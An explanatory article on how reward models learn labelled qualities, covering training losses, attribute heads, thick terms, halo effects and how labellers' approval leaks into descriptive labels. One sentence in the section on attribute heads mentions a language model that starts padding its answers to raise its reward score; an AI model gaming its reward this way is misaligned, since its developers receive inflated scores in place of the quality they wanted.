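# Training reward models to recognise described qualities, and keeping labellers' evaluations out of the labels

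## What a reward model learns from labelled qualities

A reward model reads a prompt and a response to it and returns a numerical score. Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Some generate several answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Others use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When the reward model is fitted to people's judgments, this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call reward models the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems, and note that developers usually treat them as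 disposable.

Most reward models score how much people would like a response overall. A reward model can also learn a single quality described in words, such as whether the response is concise, gets its facts right or lectures the user. This requires a labeller (a person or a language model) to mark many responses against a criterion, the wording the developer uses to ask about the quality. But a labeller's mark may reflect how much they liked the response as well as whether it had the quality, and the reward model then learns both.

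### Ratings and comparisons

The training data are either ratings or comparisons. In a rating, the labeller scores one response on a criterion, with a number or a yes or no. In a comparison, the labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, usually the one they think is better.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which of two responses was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses.

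A comparison doesn't record the reason for the preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, give the example of online votes. On some Reddit forums the top comment is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. A model given only the votes has to infer which quality earned them.

Labels now come from people, language models, or a mixture of the two. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition September 2026), Lambert reports that many teams new to the work skip human data and use language models' feedback or ready-made reward models. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the balance of human and AI labels used for the latest models. For the *RLBFF* data, more than 7,000 people wrote paragraphs of feedback on responses, and a language model, DeepSeek V3, converted them into yes/no labels on short principles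 such as "clarity". When three volunteers checked 126 of these conversions, their majority verdict matched the extracted label in 88.9% of cases, though agreement among the three was only moderate.

### The three training losses

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. Reward models mostly use one of three losses.

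For ratings the usual choice is squared error. If the labeller gave r and the model predicted p, then

loss = (p − r)²

If the model predicts 3.2 for a response rated 4, that response adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the total loss. If three labellers rate one response 4, 4 and 1, the prediction with the smallest total loss is the mean rating, 3.

For yes/no labels the model outputs a probability p that the answer is yes. Write y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The cross-entropy loss is

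loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given label. With p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 if the labeller said yes and 2.30 if the labeller said no, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a confident correct prediction lowers it. Lambert gives this as the standard loss for models that judge whether a solution to a problem is correct. The *RLBFF* model answers Yes or No to a principle that the user supplies, and its score is the log-probability of Yes minus that of No.

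Comparisons need something else, because the labeller never assigned a number to either response. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices, supposes that every response has a hidden positive strength and that a labeller picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score s, the share simplifies to

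P(A chosen over B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.4 = 1.49, so the predicted probability that a labeller chooses A is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.31 = 1.17. The next training step pushes the scores further apart after a choice of A and closer together after a choice of B. The size of the push is the probability the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.31 after a choice of A and 0.69 after a choice of B. Over many labellers the two pushes cancel when 69% of them choose A, so a gap of 0.8 means that the model predicts a 69–31 split.

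A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' scores to calculate the probability that one is chosen over the other, so scores of 6.2 and 5.4 give the same probabilities as any other pair 0.8 apart. A model trained on the question "which is more concise?" can rank responses to a prompt by concision, but its raw scores don't show whether any one of them is concise.

Reward models seem to judge overall quality about equally well whether they are trained on ratings or comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model both ways on their matched data and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two responses. The version trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. The ordinary Bradley-Terry version, trained on comparisons, scored 91.5%, and a variant that gives more weight to strong preferences scored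 92.7%. Training the ratings model further on the weighted comparisons raised its score to 93.7%. These figures don't measure how well a model recognises verbosity or coherence alone.

### One shared network, several heads

A developer who cares about several qualities could train a separate reward model for each, but sharing one network takes less computation. The shared network converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, then feeds that list to several small outputs, each with its own weights. An output that predicts the label for one criterion is called an attribute head.

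Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model of this kind, called ArmoRM, with 19 heads trained by squared error on ratings from eight datasets. They used separate heads so that developers could see how much each quality contributed to a score and change the weights. If 40% of a high score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, for example, a developer would know that the reward model favours long answers. ArmoRM sets the weights for each prompt using a small extra network, which takes the prompt as input and assigns each head a share of the total, so safety can count for much more when a request looks dangerous than when it concerns algebra.

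Separate heads also help with diagnosis. When a language model trained against the reward starts to pad its answers, the developer can check which head's score rose with the padding. But heads trained on different labels do not always measure separate qualities. Most of ArmoRM's nineteen heads correlated strongly with its verbosity head, so the team had to subtract a share of the verbosity score from the others.

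The shared network may be part of the reason. ArmoRM's came from a Bradley-Terry reward model that had already been trained to predict overall preference, and the team kept it frozen while fitting the heads, so each head could use only the features that remained after that training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a preference head and the attribute heads together on one network, because good human attribute labels are hard to collect in bulk and those from language models are lower in quality. With a 7-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the attribute heads' RewardBench score, which measures how often their average picks the preferred response, from 66.0% to 79.9%. This shows that the heads together became better at predicting preference, but it can't show that the verbosity head became better at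 measuring verbosity. The supporting theorem also assumes that attribute scores generally rise with preference, which is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness but much less so for a quality that people are divided about.

### Descriptive, evaluative and normative labels

A user asks for the cheapest way to fly from London to Edinburgh next weekend. The response gives three fares and advice on when to book, then ends with "You should also ask yourself whether this flight is worth the emissions. The train is the responsible choice." The user hadn't asked about emissions. A labeller can label this response in three ways.

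| Kind of label | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Does the response give moral advice that the user did not request? | Yes |
| Evaluative | How good is the response, from 1 to 5? | 2 |
| Normative | Does the response break the rule "give moral advice only on request"? | Yes |

The descriptive label records whether, or how far, the response has a quality. A labeller who has given up flying and one who flies every week should give the same label, because both can see the two sentences at the end of the response. Labellers may disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a bare remark that the train emits less carbon counts as advice, but those disagreements are about where the quality begins.

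The evaluative label records how good the labeller thinks the response is, or which of two responses they think is better. Labellers can legitimately disagree on this label. The first labeller might give the response a 4 and be glad somebody raised the point. Evaluative questions often mention qualities to consider before reaching an overall verdict. For example, a widely used prompt for language-model judges, which Lambert reproduces, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and the judge must then pick a single winner.

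The normative label records whether the response broke a rule or what it should have done. It depends on the rule as much as on the response. Under a guideline that lets the model mention serious harm to third parties, the same two sentences might be allowed, but the descriptive label would still be yes. A labeller might also think the rule is bad, rate the response 4, and still correctly record that it broke the rule.

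In practice, labels meant to describe a response can easily end up evaluating it. Wang and colleagues removed every principle called "helpfulness" from the *RLBFF* labels because, in their data, the word meant an overall judgement of the response. The most common principles that remained were clarity, accuracy and relevance, which are also terms of praise. The labels also came from feedback in which each annotator had first stated how helpful the response was. Asking whether the flight answer is "preachy" raises the same problem, because "preachy" is a thick term, one that people use to describe and disapprove at once.

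### Why approval ends up in the score

A reward model has no access to the quality itself. It has responses and labels, and training rewards it for finding anything in the responses that predicts the labels. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it for comparisons, the score represents whatever aspects of the response the labeller is using. If labellers asked about accuracy are swayed by a confident tone (and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer), then a confident tone predicts the label and the model will learn it. The part of a descriptive label that depends on the labeller's approval or disapproval, and not on the quality, is evaluative leakage. In the simplest case one can write

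label = quality + b × approval + random error

where b says how strongly approval pulls on the label. A model trained with squared error moves towards the average label for responses of a given kind. Random error shrinks in that average as the data grow. The middle term stays, because labellers who share a dislike all err in the same direction, and collecting more labels from them only teaches the model the dislike more exactly.

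If labellers rate the amount of unrequested moral advice on a scale from 0 to 4, the two sentences of advice in the flight answer might deserve a 1. If half the labellers give a 1 and the other half give a 3 because the advice irritates them, the average is 2. A second response, to a question about cocktails, ends with two sentences urging the reader not to drive home. Nobody minds these, so everyone gives a 1. The model learns to score the flight answer twice as high as the cocktail answer, although both contain the same amount of advice. Its developer sees a head called "moral advice" and doesn't notice that the score also reflects the labellers' irritation.

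Some evidence suggests that reward models learn unintended associations from their labels. Christian and colleagues prompted ten open reward models to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Some models scored words for minority groups near the bottom, close to words for violent crimes. The researchers attribute this to such words appearing disproportionately in the unsafe responses that labellers reject, so that the models learned to mark down the words along with the abuse. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and did not trace it through the training data.

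Agreement with the labels is weak reassurance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique before choosing between two responses. In 20 to 30% of the cases where the choice was right, the critique was wrong or dwelt on trivia, and for one small open model the figure was 44%. With two options a model can be right for a bad reason fairly often. (Another language model judged the critiques by comparing them with human ones, so the percentages are approximate, and a written critique may not reflect what actually drove the choice.)

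*RLBFF* reports a more informative comparison, though it was run for another purpose. Its test set, PrincipleBench, has 487 pairs in which three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle, such as freedom from repetition, and the other didn't. The reward model that was given the principle in words picked the right response 91.6% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that had learned only overall preferences, and was given no principle, did so 89.5% of the time and scored slightly higher on accuracy of information. Every principle in the test is something people like in a response, so a model that has learned only what people like can score nearly as well. A test that distinguishes the two kinds of model would need responses that have the quality but displease the labeller, or please the labeller without having it.

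## How evaluation enters a descriptive label

A labeller's approval or disapproval can affect the labels on the answer about flights to Edinburgh in four ways. If the criterion is "preachy", the word itself encourages disapproval. If the criterion is "accurate", a labeller annoyed by the two closing sentences on emissions may also mark down the three fares. A labeller who can't check the fares may judge them by how exact they look. And a labeller who has given up flying, or who distrusts the company behind the model, has an opinion of the answer before reading it. These effects often combine, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

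### Criteria that contain a verdict

Philosophers contrast thick terms with thin ones such as "good", "bad" and "wrong", which evaluate a thing but say very little about what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "selfish". An act can be bad in any way, but a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* adds examples from outside ethics, including "dogmatic", "wise" and "gaudy". Criteria for judging responses use many thick terms, such as "evasive", "insightful" and "long-winded".

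If "preachy" just means "gives unrequested moral advice, and that is bad", a developer can drop "that is bad" and ask labellers only whether a response gives unrequested moral advice. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thick terms can be split into description and evaluation like this. Bernard Williams, whose *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) made the idea of thick concepts famous, thought they can't, and Hilary Putnam later agreed.

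The best-known argument on their side is John McDowell's, in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981). McDowell considered an outsider who has watched a community apply an evaluative word many times but doesn't understand why its members care about the things they apply it to. He doubted that the outsider could reliably apply the word to new cases, because those things may have nothing in common that is visible from outside the community's point of view. "Preachy" is plausibly such a word. The sentence about the train is preachy after a question about cheap fares but not after a question about cutting one's carbon footprint. Adding "unrequested" to the definition handles both cases, but it wrongly excludes a sermon given to someone who asked for moral advice. If McDowell is right, there may be no complete list of such repairs.

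Most philosophers have disagreed with him. R. M. Hare held that the descriptive part of a thick term can be stated without the evaluation. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) concede more. They hold that the description may specify only a general kind of feature, and the evaluation then determines which features of that kind count. The two parts are still distinct on their account, but it is less useful to a developer than Hare's because, without its evaluation, a criterion would no longer determine which responses it covers.

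The separabilists also disagree about how the evaluation gets attached to the word. It may be part of the word's meaning, as "unmarried" is part of the meaning of "bachelor", or listeners may infer it, as they infer from "I ate some of the cookies" that the speaker left a few. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, used a test from linguistics to investigate this. A speaker can take back an inference without contradiction ("I ate some of the cookies, in fact all of them") but can't take back part of a word's meaning. They asked 779 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes), whether a speaker named Sally contradicted herself when she said something and then withdrew part of it.

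| What Sally withdrew | Example | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word's meaning | It's a couch, but I'm not saying it's furniture | 7.33 |
| The criticism in a negative thick term | Amy is rude, but I'm not saying anything negative about her | 7.21 |
| The praise in a positive thick term | Amy is friendly, but I'm not saying anything positive about her | 6.22 |
| An inference that listeners usually draw | Zoe ate some of the cookies, but I'm not saying she left any | 3.04 |
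| An inference that depends on the occasion | This chocolate is good value, but I'm not saying we should buy it | 2.70 |

The results for thick terms were close to those for the couch example and far from those for the cookies example, which favours the view that the evaluation is part of the term's meaning. This doesn't refute Williams or McDowell, because an evaluation that can't be separated from the description would also be hard to withdraw. Willemsen and Reuter accept this. They treat separability as plausible enough to test, but don't claim that it is correct. The results are also compatible with the view that a word presupposes the evaluation or conveys it by convention.

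Nobody in the philosophical debate had predicted the gap between criticism and praise. It appeared in all six pairs of words, and again when the sentences described what Amy did rather than what she is like (7.29 against 5.98). The gap may arise because people find it easier to imagine someone being too honest than someone being cruel to just the right degree, though the researchers point out that this explanation works less well for character than for single acts.

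The experiment used twelve words for people's conduct, none of them a typical criterion for text. It also measured what a speaker is committed to by using a word, whereas a developer needs to know whether a labeller's dislike changes which responses get the word. The two are closely related, though. Someone who calls the flight answer preachy has criticised it, so a labeller who sees the two sentences and doesn't mind them has a good reason to answer no. If the difference between criticism and praise carries over to text, labellers' evaluations will affect "preachy" and "long-winded" more than "thorough" or "clear".

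A word can also have pleasant associations without being thick. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen distinguish "courageous" from plainly descriptive adjectives like "narrow" and from "sunny", which describes something people happen to like. They look at how often "truly" and "really" precede each adjective, since these modifiers often bring out an evaluation. "Concise" could plausibly belong with either "courageous" or "sunny".

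A developer does not need to settle the dispute over separability, because labels collected under a thick word will contain some evaluation whichever side is right. If the description can be separated from the evaluation, a plainer question could pick out the same responses. Otherwise it could pick out only a similar set, which the developer may decide is good enough.

### Impressions that spread to other ratings

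Labels for a descriptive criterion can still reflect approval when the labeller has formed an opinion of the response as a whole. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike called this the halo effect. He studied the separate marks that army officers gave for qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and complained that the correlations between the marks were "too high and too even" (Thorndike, 1920). A correlation of 0 means that one mark is no help in predicting the other, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one officer who rated 137 aviation cadets: intelligence correlated 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. For three other raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

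The similarity of the correlations matters as much as their size. We would expect intelligence to have more to do with leadership than with physique, so if the ratings of all three correlate about equally, a general feeling about the man is a likely reason. Thorndike made the same point with flying. Although it is a specialised skill, ratings of it had an average correlation of 0.67, across eight judges, with ratings of general merit as an officer.

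Thorndike had no other measurement of the true qualities, so all of this depends on a guess about how strongly they are correlated. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that such correlations can't show that the effect exists. Pleasant people might really be better looking. Or two judges might have different tastes that each produce a correlation. Suppose a football player likes hearty men and finds brawny ones handsome, while a drama student likes witty men and finds lean ones handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, each judge's ratings of likability and looks will be correlated, although neither judgment affected the other. Correlations between attribute heads, like those in ArmoRM, could also arise in these ways without a halo effect.

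Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him act warm and respectful towards students. The other half saw him act cold, explaining for instance that he set weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. When students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, the warm version averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18. Most students who saw the warm version called his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version called them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but very few of the cold group did.

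The instructor might simply have smiled more when he was being warm. To check, the researchers showed the videos without sound to 34 more students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. This answers the objection for those two qualities, but not for his accent, which these students couldn't hear and which he might have softened while playing the friendly part.

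The students didn't notice that how much they liked the teacher had influenced their other ratings. When the researchers asked 34 of them whether it had, most said it hadn't. The researchers asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said that these had made them like him less. This is a problem for any plan that relies on telling labellers to keep their feelings out of their labels, because a labeller who is unaware of an influence can't easily correct for it.

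The experiment did not, however, test descriptive labels. The students rated each attribute from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating", rather than saying how strong the accent was or how often the man gestured. The experiment shows that an overall evaluation changes evaluations of the parts, even when the parts are in plain view, but it might have affected descriptive answers less. A labeller who dislikes the flight answer may well call its tone irritating, but would be less likely to miscount the fares.

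### Cues that stand in for the quality

Labellers often can't see the quality they are labelling. They can see whether a response contains two sentences of moral advice, but they can't see whether a train fare is correct, and they may not be paid for the time it takes to check. Instead, they infer the answer from what they can see. Psychologists describe this with the lens model, in which a judge perceives a quality only through cues that are more or less reliably connected with it. Suppose one response gives the correct fare in six words, and another gives a wrong fare to the penny, under a heading, with a paragraph on railcards. A labeller in a hurry may score the second higher for accuracy.

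Length and an assured tone are often suspected of influencing labels. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with people's ratings as were text measures of the qualities those people had been asked about. It also cites an experiment in which assertive responses seemed more factual than they were.

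A cue can mislead a labeller without bringing in evaluation. A labeller may find the railcard paragraph tedious and still take it as a sign that the writer knew the subject. This is an ordinary mistake about accuracy, which the labeller could correct with a fare table. Evaluation enters when the cue makes the response seem better and the labeller then guesses its unknown qualities from that good impression. Research on reading suggests that this happens, since text that is easier to read leaves a better impression whatever it contains. Nisbett and Wilson treat this kind of guessing as the weaker form of the halo effect, because it doesn't require the judge to distort anything they can see. For a reward model the weaker form may be the larger problem, because developers want to measure many qualities that a labeller can't check by looking, such as accuracy, completeness and sound reasoning.

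### Attitudes that come before the reading

Labellers can also hold an evaluation before they read anything, such as a view on the topic. Someone who has given up flying may read "The train is the responsible choice" as plain information about the journey, and so label it as not containing moral advice.

The evaluation that enters a label may be of the author. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which male students marked an essay substantially higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed the writer was unattractive. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

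It may also concern the system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models, three OpenAI GPT models and three Anthropic Claude models. A page introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw a true description, another third read about a stronger model than the one they had (some were using GPT-3.5 and thought it was GPT-5), and the rest read about a weaker one. Everyone then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

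Before using the model, participants whose model had been oversold rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for those whose model had been undersold. For perceived intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. Participants had only the descriptions to go on, so these differences show little more than that the descriptions worked. After the three tasks, participants rated the undersold models higher than before and the oversold ones lower. Morabito and colleagues say that the gap narrowed but did not close. They report neither the averages after use nor a test of the remaining gap, so it is hard to know how much of the original difference remained.

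The evidence about the work itself is stronger. When GPT-5 scored what people had produced, better models led to better scores and the descriptions made no detectable difference. How far a person's opinion of the model had moved was predicted by whether they thought it had met expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it, but not by the scores. However, the scores were noisy enough that they could have hidden a real connection with opinions. They correlated only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better.

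The study also shows that a favourable description can lead to disappointment. After the last task, which involved the initials, participants with oversold models were less likely to say that the model had met or exceeded their expectations (2.06 on a three-point scale, against 2.37 for undersold models). A labeller who thinks highly of a system may therefore judge its answers leniently or be disappointed by them, depending on how the question is worded.

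Participants in this study evaluated how useful and intelligent a system seemed, and did not describe its responses. The study is evidence that a name and a few scores can shift a person's evaluation of a system even when the system stays the same. It did not measure how much of that shift would reach a descriptive label, such as the number of sources cited, and this depends on the criterion.

### An equation for the label

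The equation from the previous section, in shorter symbols, keeps these two things apart:

L = q + λe + noise

L is the label, q is the quality and e is the labeller's evaluation. The value of λ, which replaces b, is positive for a flattering criterion such as "insightful" and negative for "preachy", where dislike raises the label. It should be close to zero for a count of the fares.

A thick term, which both describes and evaluates, increases the magnitude of λ, the weight of the labeller's evaluation e in the label. A prior attitude changes e itself. A halo effect occurs when the same e enters the labels for several criteria. A cue such as length acts through e if it makes the response seem better; otherwise, it needs a separate term in the model.

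Psychologists who study how people judge one another's personalities use nearly the same equation. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015), in *A model of "substance" and "evaluation" in person judgments*, write

rating = t × true score + a × attitude + error

where t and a belong to the questionnaire item, and the attitude is one judge's attitude to one person. Setting t to 1 gives the equation for L, with a in the place of λ. Leising and colleagues take a to be more or less the evaluative tone of the item's wording. "Firm" and "severe", a pair of the kind that the psychologist Dean Peabody used to separate description from evaluation, have about the same t and different values of a.

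They tested the model on 80,114 ratings. As the model predicts, liking a person raised ratings on flattering items, lowered them on unflattering ones, and had an average effect close to zero. Differences in how desirable the items sounded accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the variation between items in the effect of liking. The true score still mattered most, with a standardised coefficient of 0.54 against 0.20 for the combination of liking and desirability. The judges already had settled feelings about the people they were describing, so the effect sizes may not carry over to strangers reading a chatbot's answers. The finding that an item's wording governs how much a judge's attitude affects the rating seems more likely to carry over.

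The model also assumes that q and e are independent. This will often be false for responses, because people like an accurate answer partly for being accurate. The arithmetic below keeps the assumption, but when it is false, approval is harder to distinguish from the quality, and a test cannot distinguish them if it contains only responses that are both accurate and well liked.

### What averaging removes

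Take two criteria whose true qualities have nothing to do with each other, such as whether a response names its sources and whether it uses short sentences. Let each quality and the evaluation have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely something varies between responses), set λ to 0.6 for both criteria, and let the noise have a variance of 0.25. With one labeller,

variance of each label = 1 + 0.6² + 0.25 = 1.61

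covariance of the two labels = 0.6² = 0.36

correlation = 0.36 / 1.61 = 0.22

The true correlation is zero. The labels correlate at 0.22 because the same evaluation went into both.

Averaging labels from more labellers makes the labels more precise, but it also strengthens the false connection between the criteria if the labellers evaluate each response alike. With ten such labellers, averaging cuts the variance of the noise to 0.025 and leaves everything else unchanged. The correlation rises to 0.36 / 1.385, or 0.26, because there is less noise to weaken it.

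If the ten labellers' evaluations are instead unrelated, the variance that evaluation contributes to the average falls to a tenth, from 0.36 to 0.036, and the correlation drops to 0.036 / 1.061, or 0.03. Labellers may also fall between these extremes, sharing some of their likes and dislikes.

| How much of the variance in evaluation the labellers share | Correlation, one labeller | Correlation, average of ten |
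|---|---|---|
| All | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Half | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| None | 0.22 | 0.03 |

One labeller's data look identical in all three cases, so they can't tell a developer whether more labellers would help.

*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) divides a judge's attitude towards a person into three parts, which also apply to labellers judging responses. One part is shared by everyone who judges that person, one is the judge's general warmth or sternness towards everybody, and one is specific to that judge and that person. Averaging over labellers removes the specific part. General warmth or sternness does no harm if the same labellers see every response, since it shifts all the labels equally, but it distorts comparisons when different labellers see different responses. The shared part remains however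 many labellers there are. Labellers who come from one country or age group, or who have all read the same guidelines, will probably share a good deal of their attitudes, and ten runs of one language model will probably share even more.

High agreement between labellers doesn't rule out leakage either. With the same numbers and no leakage, two labellers' labels for one criterion would correlate at 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. Leakage from a shared evaluation raises this to 1.36 / 1.61, or 0.84, so the contaminated labels look slightly more reliable. If the evaluations are unrelated, the correlation falls to 0.62. In the 2015 model, as its developers point out, judges can even agree well on an item that reflects nothing real about the person. If q is removed from the equation, the labels of two labellers who share an evaluation still correlate at 0.36 / 0.61, or 0.59.

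### What leakage costs when the label selects responses

Suppose the developer has so many labels that the noise is gone, and the reward model has learned q + 0.6e exactly. The developer uses it to pick responses that score two standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation of this score is √1.36, or 1.17, so the chosen responses score 2.33. If q and e follow bell curves, the averages among the chosen responses are

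q = 2.33 / 1.36 = 1.71

e = 0.6 × 2.33 / 1.36 = 1.03

With a clean label, the chosen responses would have been 2 standard deviations above average in the quality and no better liked than average. The developer loses about a seventh of the intended gain in the quality, and might not notice. But the chosen responses are also one standard deviation better liked than average, for reasons unrelated to the criterion.

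With a negative criterion, the signs change. A developer who wants less moralising collects labels for "preachy", with λ at −0.6, and picks responses that score two standard deviations below average. These contain 1.71 standard deviations less unrequested moral advice than average, and labellers again like them more than average, by 1.03 standard deviations. Labellers may like them because they are polite, well organised, or on the labellers' side about flying. Since one standard deviation of approval offsets 0.6 standard deviations of advice, a response that labellers agree with can contain noticeably more moral advice than one they dislike and still get the same score for preachiness.

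## Deciding whether to ask for a description or a judgment

A developer who wants less moralising could ask labellers whether each response gives unrequested moral advice. Or the developer could show them the rule "give moral advice only on request" and ask whether the response breaks it. People answer these two questions differently, even though a response breaks the rule exactly when it gives unrequested advice. So the developer can't simply use whichever labels are cheaper, and has to know what the labels are for before writing the question.

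### The same facts, with and without a rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented four codes, each forbidding three things.

| Setting | What people labelled | What the code forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photos of meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
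| Pet | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; an aggressive appearance |
| Comment | Comments from online forums | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 people labelled each one in each condition. In the descriptive condition, labellers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then counted any yes as a violation of the code. In the normative condition, labellers read the code, said whether the photo or comment violated it, and then marked which of the three features were their reasons. Nobody labelled the same setting in both conditions.

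In all four settings the descriptive condition produced more violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

Some of this gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. If a labeller wrongly says yes to each of three features 10% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one wrong yes, and so of a false violation, is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But combining the answers can't explain all of the gap, because labellers who had read the code also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often than labellers who hadn't.

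The researchers also tested whether the labels for each individual photo and comment differed significantly between the two conditions. They did for 37.8% of the meal photos but only 3.5% of the comments. At the usual threshold of 0.05, such a test can flag up to 5% of items even when there is no difference, so the figure for comments isn't evidence that any particular comment was labelled differently. The average gap for comments was still far too consistent to be chance. Labels for meals differed more often in unclear cases, with significant differences for 63% of the meals on which the descriptive labellers had disagreed with each other by at least 20%.

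### Possible reasons for the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the normative group answered differently because it had more context. Bare shoulders may count as high skin exposure at work but not at a party, and only people who had read the dress code knew that the outfit was for an office or school. The researchers therefore gave a third group the descriptive questions along with the context. They told meal labellers, for example, that the aim was to evaluate whether the food was "healthy and wholesome". The third group's answers still differed significantly from the normative ones in every setting. For meals and dogs, they didn't differ significantly from the answers of people who had no context. For comments, the context increased the share with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%. Knowing that the question was whether a comment was "respectful" may have made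 labellers readier to notice offence.

The order of the questions might also matter. Simon and Mahan (1970) found that jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act. A labeller who has just answered "no violation" can't then report a large dog without contradicting herself, so giving the verdict first might make her less likely to report the features. When labellers assessed the features first, however, the judgments of violation did not change significantly. Nor did they change when the question was whether an object complied with the code instead of whether it violated it. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects. People who know the rule can also tell which verdict their answers about features will support, whichever question comes first.

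The researchers' suggested explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding a violation may harm somebody in a way that wrongly calling a dog large does not. If false accusations seem worse than missed violations, a careful labeller will want to be surer before saying there is a violation.

A little decision theory shows how much this could matter. Let p be the labeller's confidence that the dog is large, A the cost of a wrong yes and M the cost of a wrong no. The expected cost of saying yes is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of saying no is p × M. Saying yes is therefore better when

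p > A / (A + M)

If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, a labeller should say yes whenever they are more than one-half confident. If a wrong yes is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds. Suppose that 12 of 20 labellers think a middling dog is more likely than not to be large, but only 7 are more than two-thirds sure. The descriptive question, with the lower threshold, will get 60% yes, and the normative question, with the higher one, will get 35%, although each labeller is equally confident in both conditions.

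This explanation is plausible, but in MIT News' *Study*, an article that accompanied the paper, Balagopalan says that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises. The pattern across settings doesn't obviously support it either, since the gaps were smallest for clothes and comments, where a violation most clearly counts against a person. That comparison is imperfect, because "large" and "high sugar content" are arguably vaguer than "obscene language" and leave more room for doubt. It is also unclear whether labellers would be lenient towards a chatbot, which isn't harmed when they find a violation.

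If labellers are reluctant to say that a response broke a rule, their leniency will work against the leakage described in the previous section, where disliking a response makes a labeller more likely to call it preachy. The two effects could partly cancel in a set of normative labels, so that the overall rate of violations looks right while the labels on individual responses are wrong.

### What models learned from each kind of label

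To find out whether the gap matters for machine learning, Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels. Each classifier was a shared network with four outputs, one for the violation and one for each of three features, much like a reward model with attribute heads. They tested all the classifiers on new items with normative labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people had judged there was none.

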